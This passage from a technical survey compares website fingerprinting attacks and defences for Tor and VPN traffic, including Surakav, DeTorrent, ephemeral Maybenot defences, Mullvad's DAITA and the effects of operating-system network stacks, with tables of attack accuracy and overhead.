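Surakav could have a provable guarantee if it followed its reference traces exactly, with the tolerance δ at 0 and no skipped replies. When the load ends would still depend on the page. Surakav could hide most of this dependence by stopping only at the end of a reference trace, much as Tamaraw keeps sending until its packet count reaches a multiple of L.

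The proof would then be short. Let R stand for all the random choices, meaning the patterns and waiting times, and N for the number of reference traces that the load uses. Together they determine everything the eavesdropper sees. Even if the attacker knows R, which does not depend on the page, the best accuracy over n equally likely pages is

(1/n) × Σ_N max over pages w of P(N | w, R) ≤ m/n,

where m is the number of values that N can take. Each term in the sum is at most 1, which gives the inequality. With 100 pages and loads that never need more than five reference traces, no classifier could exceed 5%. The patterns need not be realistic, but both ends must keep to the schedule whatever the page is doing and know when the page has finished, as with Tamaraw.

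Provable Surakav would probably need more data than Tamaraw, perhaps with shorter delays. At zero tolerance, Surakav already added more data than Tamaraw (120% against 99%), with slightly less delay. Sending the replies it now skips would add more, and a page that finished halfway through a pattern would carry dummies for the other half. Gong and colleagues did not build such a version. Adaptive Tamaraw's method might reduce this version's overhead by switching at a fixed time to patterns suited to a group of similar pages.

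The proof fails for any tolerance above zero. If the reference burst is 50 cells and δ is 0.4, the regulator can send any number from 30 to 70. Those 41 possible sizes could carry up to 5.4 bits, so two bursts could in principle identify one of 100 sites. Even a regulator limited to two sizes could reveal one bit per burst, enough to separate 100 sites after seven bursts. Surakav surely leaks far less than this per burst, but showing how much less requires measuring how the queue of waiting data behaves on real websites.

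DeTorrent has no comparable setting. It never delays real cells, so a load always contains at least the page's own cells at their original times. It can therefore make a small page match a large one only by padding it to the large page's size.

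## Real browsing and real networks: what has been tested and deployed by 2026

Nearly all the attack accuracies reported so far come from scripted browsers that open a page, wait for it to load and close it. People scroll, search and watch videos, often without leaving the page. Two recent studies measured how well attacks work on less regular traffic, and both are relevant to defences that start a new pattern with every page load. Few defences of any kind have been used outside the laboratory.

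### Thirty people on twenty websites

Song, Mekala and colleagues, in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), paid 30 people $20 an hour to browse 20 popular websites in a university laboratory. The sites included YouTube, Amazon, Reddit and Wikipedia. Participants did a few set tasks on each site, such as searching for a product, and then browsed freely. This usually took 20 to 40 minutes in all. In more than 60% of sessions, the participant spent over ten minutes at a stretch on a single page. Many modern sites fetch new content as the user scrolls, so an eavesdropper sees no clear start or end of a page load.

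Song and colleagues therefore cut the recordings into pieces of 5,000 packets and trained nine classifiers to identify the website each piece came from. They also recorded traffic from the same sites with a scripted crawler. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Training traffic | Test traffic | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok | Range of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Crawler | 85% | 82% | 82–99% |
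| People | The same people | 78% | 80% | 58–80% |
| People | A person not in the training data | 49% | 51% | 25–51% |
| Crawler | People | 3% | 4% | 2–10% |

Classifiers trained on crawler traffic were almost useless against people's browsing, with average recall between 4% and 10%. Guessing among 20 sites would give 5%. The second row overstates how well an attacker would do, because pieces of one person's browsing appear in both the training and the test data. The third row is closer to a real attack.

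These figures don't transfer directly to Tor, because the participants used ordinary Chromium and the classifiers could use packet sizes, which Tor's fixed-size cells mostly hide. The crawler was also crude, so a better script might narrow the gap. The collapse in accuracy mainly shows that an attacker needs training data that resembles the victim's browsing, as did the Stanford replication of Deep Fingerprinting.

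### Language models as stand-ins for users

Paying people to generate traffic cost about $35 per gigabyte, so Song and colleagues tried software agents, which cost about $10 per gigabyte. One agent, running on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given a screenshot and a persona, such as a price-conscious shopper, and chose the next step. A second Claude agent carried out that step in a real browser. Together they produced 1,000 traffic samples for each of ten sites.

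Adding the agents' traffic to the human recordings raised Tik-Tok's accuracy from 50.3% to 84.9% in a test with five sites and a person not in the training data. The accuracies in the 80% range that the paper's abstract attributes to the agents' traffic also required human recordings. With the agents' traffic alone, two of the classifiers reached 60.3% and 51.8%. Most classifiers trained on the crawler's traffic stayed below 17%, even with eight times as many recordings. An attacker who cannot record real users can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, at least for a handful of sites.

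### Defences with no page load to start from

Song and colleagues then applied three defences to the ten-site traffic. The attacker trained a classifier called WFNet on defended traffic from people and agents, and tested it on traffic from a new person.

| Defence | 500 training pieces per site | 2,000 training pieces per site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 76.0% |
| FRONT | 52.6% | 70.6% |
| Palette | 45.8% | 64.7% |
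| TrafficSliver | 37.7% | 59.2% |

FRONT lowered accuracy by only five percentage points against the better-trained attacker. Song and colleagues attribute this to its dummy packets coming mostly at the start of a trace, while the attacker may see a piece from anywhere in the session. Palette needs a site's traffic to fall into a few stable patterns, and interactive sites vary too much for that. The ranking of the defences is tentative because Song and colleagues used one classifier and did not report overheads.

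DeTorrent should have the same weakness, because it pads only the first 50 seconds of a load, about 8% of a ten-minute stay on one page. Surakav generates new reference traces for as long as the page is loading, so it could in principle protect a long session, but it needs a rule for when loading has ended. Stopping whenever the user pauses would reveal the pauses, and never stopping would mean sending dummies for as long as the page stays open. Song and colleagues tested neither defence.

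### Six difficulties, mostly one at a time

The other study, *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 attacks on Tor traffic under six realistic difficulties. The measures in the table differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Difficulty | Deep Fingerprinting | RF | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three defences on each trace, at random | 70.4% | 95.8% | RF, 95.8% |
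| Test loads recorded up to 480 days after training | 52.5% | 69.1% | RF, 69.1% |
| 480 days later, with ten new loads per site for retraining | 43.2% | 70.0% | RF, 70.0% |
| Only the first 40% of the loading time visible | 40.7% | 70.3% | Holmes, 90.5% |
| Two to five tabs open (precision of top guesses) | 32.6% | 3.4% | ARES, 64.4% |

No attack did well in every test. RF was the strongest in the first three rows but failed completely with several tabs, because its neural network is designed for traces of a single site. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that counting cells per time slot can still work with several tabs if the neural network allows for overlapping pages.

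The sixth difficulty was an open world taken from GTT23, a collection of traces from real Tor users. The best attack's precision was about 50% with one ordinary visit per monitored visit, and 36% with five. Shadbeh and colleagues reached 95.6% precision with ten ordinary visits per monitored visit. One likely reason for the difference is that they monitored particular pages, whereas GTT23 contains whatever people did on each site.

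A real eavesdropper faces these problems together, but only the test in the third row combines two of them, ageing data and scarce recordings. No test combined a defence with any of the other problems. A defence that fails in the laboratory might still help someone with four tabs open, but nobody has measured by how much.

RF reached 95.8% on the traces in the first row, which used WTF-PAD, FRONT or Walkie-Talkie, so choosing at random among a few known defences adds almost nothing. Holmes, an attack built for early recognition, needed only 40% of the loading time, so a defence has to start immediately. The human recordings suggest that it also has to continue long after the first seconds.

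### Why Tor prefers dummies to delays

Tor's padding framework lets developers write small state machines that send dummy cells between a user and a chosen relay. In *Circuit Padding Developer Documentation*, Perry and Kadianakis write that they deliberately gave the framework no way to delay real cells, and that Tor is unlikely to deploy defences that require delay. They acknowledge that delaying cells would give better protection for less bandwidth.

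Perry and Kadianakis object to shaping defences mainly because of the memory they use. An efficient shaping defence keeps some real cells waiting at all times, because it must send a dummy whenever its queue is empty. A fast relay carries hundreds of thousands of circuits. If it held 100 cells for each of 200,000 circuits, the queues would take up about 10 GB. When they wrote, Tor's flow control used fixed limits, so a relay with growing queues had no way to slow senders down. They also argue that bandwidth keeps getting cheaper, while the speed of light sets a minimum delay.

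A later Tor Project proposal for congestion control would replace the fixed limits with adjustable ones and shorten relays' queues, which would weaken the objection about memory but not the one about speed. Perry and Kadianakis also leave open the possibility of adding delays for onion services, which used less than 1% of Tor's bandwidth. The software at either end of an onion service connection could agree to add delays without involving the relays. This is probably the easiest place in Tor to try something like Surakav, although the few users who opted in might stand out.

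All this favours DeTorrent over Surakav, but padding can also slow page loads. In *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) simulated a connection of limited capacity and found that dummies delayed real data. FRONT, which never deliberately delays a cell, lengthened page loads by 111% while adding only 18% more data. On another set of recordings, it lengthened them by 3%. The simulator tends to overestimate delay, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

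### What Tor runs today

The Tor Project's *Circuit-level padding* specification lists two pairs of padding machines in use. They are designed to make the first ten cells of the circuits that users open to onion services look like those of ordinary circuits, and they add about 11 padding cells to one type of circuit and four to the other. Neither pair hides which website a user visits.

They don't fully achieve their narrower purpose either. Using recordings from the live network, Pulls and colleagues confirmed that Deep Fingerprinting and RF could distinguish the two kinds of circuit 99.9% of the time from the first 30 cells. Their own defence lowered this to 90%, but it increased the average circuit's opening exchange from 15 to 80 KiB and delayed it by 0.9 seconds.

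Tor's policy on delay may be softening. The Tor Project's *tor-proto 0.41.0*, part of a newer implementation of Tor, has an optional padding feature whose options include letting a real cell pass a block on outgoing traffic. This suggests that the developers are allowing for defences that delay traffic, but it does not mean that Tor users have one.

### Maybenot and a fresh defence for every connection

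Maybenot extends the idea of Tor's framework to other software and allows delays. One or more state machines run at each end of a connection. In each state, a machine can schedule a dummy packet, block outgoing traffic for a while or set a timer. Events such as the arrival of a packet move the machine to another state with fixed probabilities. Limits on padding and blocking restrict the overhead.

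Earlier designers looked for one good defence, whereas Pulls and colleagues generate a very large number of mediocre ones and use a different one for each connection. They call this an ephemeral defence.

1. A program builds random machines from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same machines. It rejects any machine that could get stuck in one state.
2. It simulates them on a small set of traces, typically 10 to 30, and keeps those whose data and time overheads fall within chosen ranges.
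3. It combines the survivors at random. Taking one or two from 1,000 machines at each end gives about 250 billion defences.
4. Each connection gets its own combination, and the operator can adjust the limits to trade protection against overhead.

The attacker can know the whole procedure without knowing which defence a particular user has. Pulls and colleagues compare this to publishing an encryption method while keeping the key secret.

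The tests used the varied-page recordings by Mathews and colleagues, in simulation and in a closed world. The last column gives results for an attacker who kept applying newly drawn defences to the training traces until accuracy stopped improving. The table omits the limits on connection capacity.

| Defence | Data overhead | Time overhead | Best attack, ordinary training | Best attack, prolonged training |
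|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| FRONT | 73% | 0% | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| Ephemeral, padding only | 59% | 0% | 75.2% | 93.5% |
| RegulaTor | 90% | 8% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Ephemeral, with blocking | 98% | 68% | 26.0% | 78.3% |
| Tamaraw | 129% | 73% | 32.5% | 44.8% |

Prolonged training of the attacker removed most of the advantage of a secret defence. An attacker trained on enough random defences learns to overcome new ones, much as training on many secrets improved the attack on Dolos. Padding-only defences gave almost no protection after this training. Tamaraw can detect the end of a page load no better than Surakav can. It did worse than in earlier studies because it stopped after a period without real traffic, which partly reveals when the page finished.

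Ephemeral defences adapted well to new conditions. Pulls and colleagues reused the same settings on the undefended recordings from the 2022 Surakav study, with ordinary training. The best attack identified 94% of loads under RegulaTor and 56% under the blocking version of the ephemeral defence. RegulaTor's settings had fitted the first set of recordings too closely.

### DAITA, and whether anyone uses a GAN

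The Swedish VPN company Mullvad released DAITA (Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis) in May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Mullvad VPN promises to be even better at protecting you against AI*. Mullvad built it on Maybenot, according to the company's *Introducing Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis (DAITA)*. When users switch it on in the VPN's app, DAITA makes all packets the same size and adds dummy ones. Mullvad's *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms* announced much lower overhead and settings that vary between connections.

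Pulls and colleagues describe the system behind DAITA. The VPN server keeps a database of ephemeral defences and sends one to the user's software at the start of each connection. After about a year, thousands of people were using DAITA daily. It protects against someone watching the link between the user and the VPN server, but not against Mullvad. Pulls and colleagues expect that it makes the VPN easier for censors to recognise. The accuracies in the table come from simulations on Tor recordings, so they do not measure the protection that DAITA's users get.

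Nym, another privacy network, adds delays and cover traffic by design. *Website fingerprinting on Nym* (Jollès, Wicky and colleagues, 2026) found that its traffic still leaks features useful for fingerprinting.

Neither Tor nor Mullvad uses a GAN-based defence, and no other public service is known to run one. Surakav and DeTorrent remain research prototypes. Pulls and colleagues point out that neither can run as a state machine, so neither fits Tor's padding framework or Maybenot. A neural network could still help design these machines. Perry and Kadianakis list GANs among the methods for finding good machines, but the ones DAITA now uses come from random search.

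### The operating system has the last word on timing

Even a well-designed pattern may not leave the computer as planned. Lavrentieva, Juarez and Honda (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Network Stacks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, point out that many defences run inside an application, which hands its data to the operating system's network stack. The stack decides when to send the data and how to divide it into packets. TCP, the protocol that carries Tor's cells, stops sending when too much data is still awaiting acknowledgement. The network card may then cut large blocks into packets and send them back to back, whatever gaps the application intended.

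If Surakav's proxy releases a burst of 70 cells (about 36 KB, or 25 full-sized packets) when TCP can send only ten packets, the eavesdropper sees ten at first and the rest at least one round trip later, perhaps merged with the next burst. Simulations on edited recordings miss this effect. The live tests of Surakav and DeTorrent included it, but only for the connections they used.

Lavrentieva and colleagues propose Stob, a system that would let the network stack enforce a defence's packet sizes and departure times without sending faster than the network allows. In a speed test, a simple version of this control carried at least 19.7 gigabits per second on one connection, far more than a home user needs.

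The evidence for better protection is much weaker, and precise timing helps only if the planned traffic pattern hides which site is being visited. One test used recordings of nine websites, edited to split large packets in two and lengthen the gaps between packets by 10% to 30%. The k-fingerprinting attack's accuracy on the first 45 packets fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but on complete loads it rose from 96.3% to 99.2%.

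Lavrentieva and colleagues also consider dummies worse than delays, because dummies use bandwidth that a delay would leave free for others. Perry and Kadianakis conclude the opposite for Tor. Both can be right, since a web server delays only its own data, while a Tor relay would have to store cells for all its users.

Incoming traffic is also a problem in Tor because the middle relay would shape it, but the guard sends the packets that an eavesdropper records near the user. Controlling the middle relay's network stack would therefore not be enough. The guard would also have to preserve the timing of the cells it receives.
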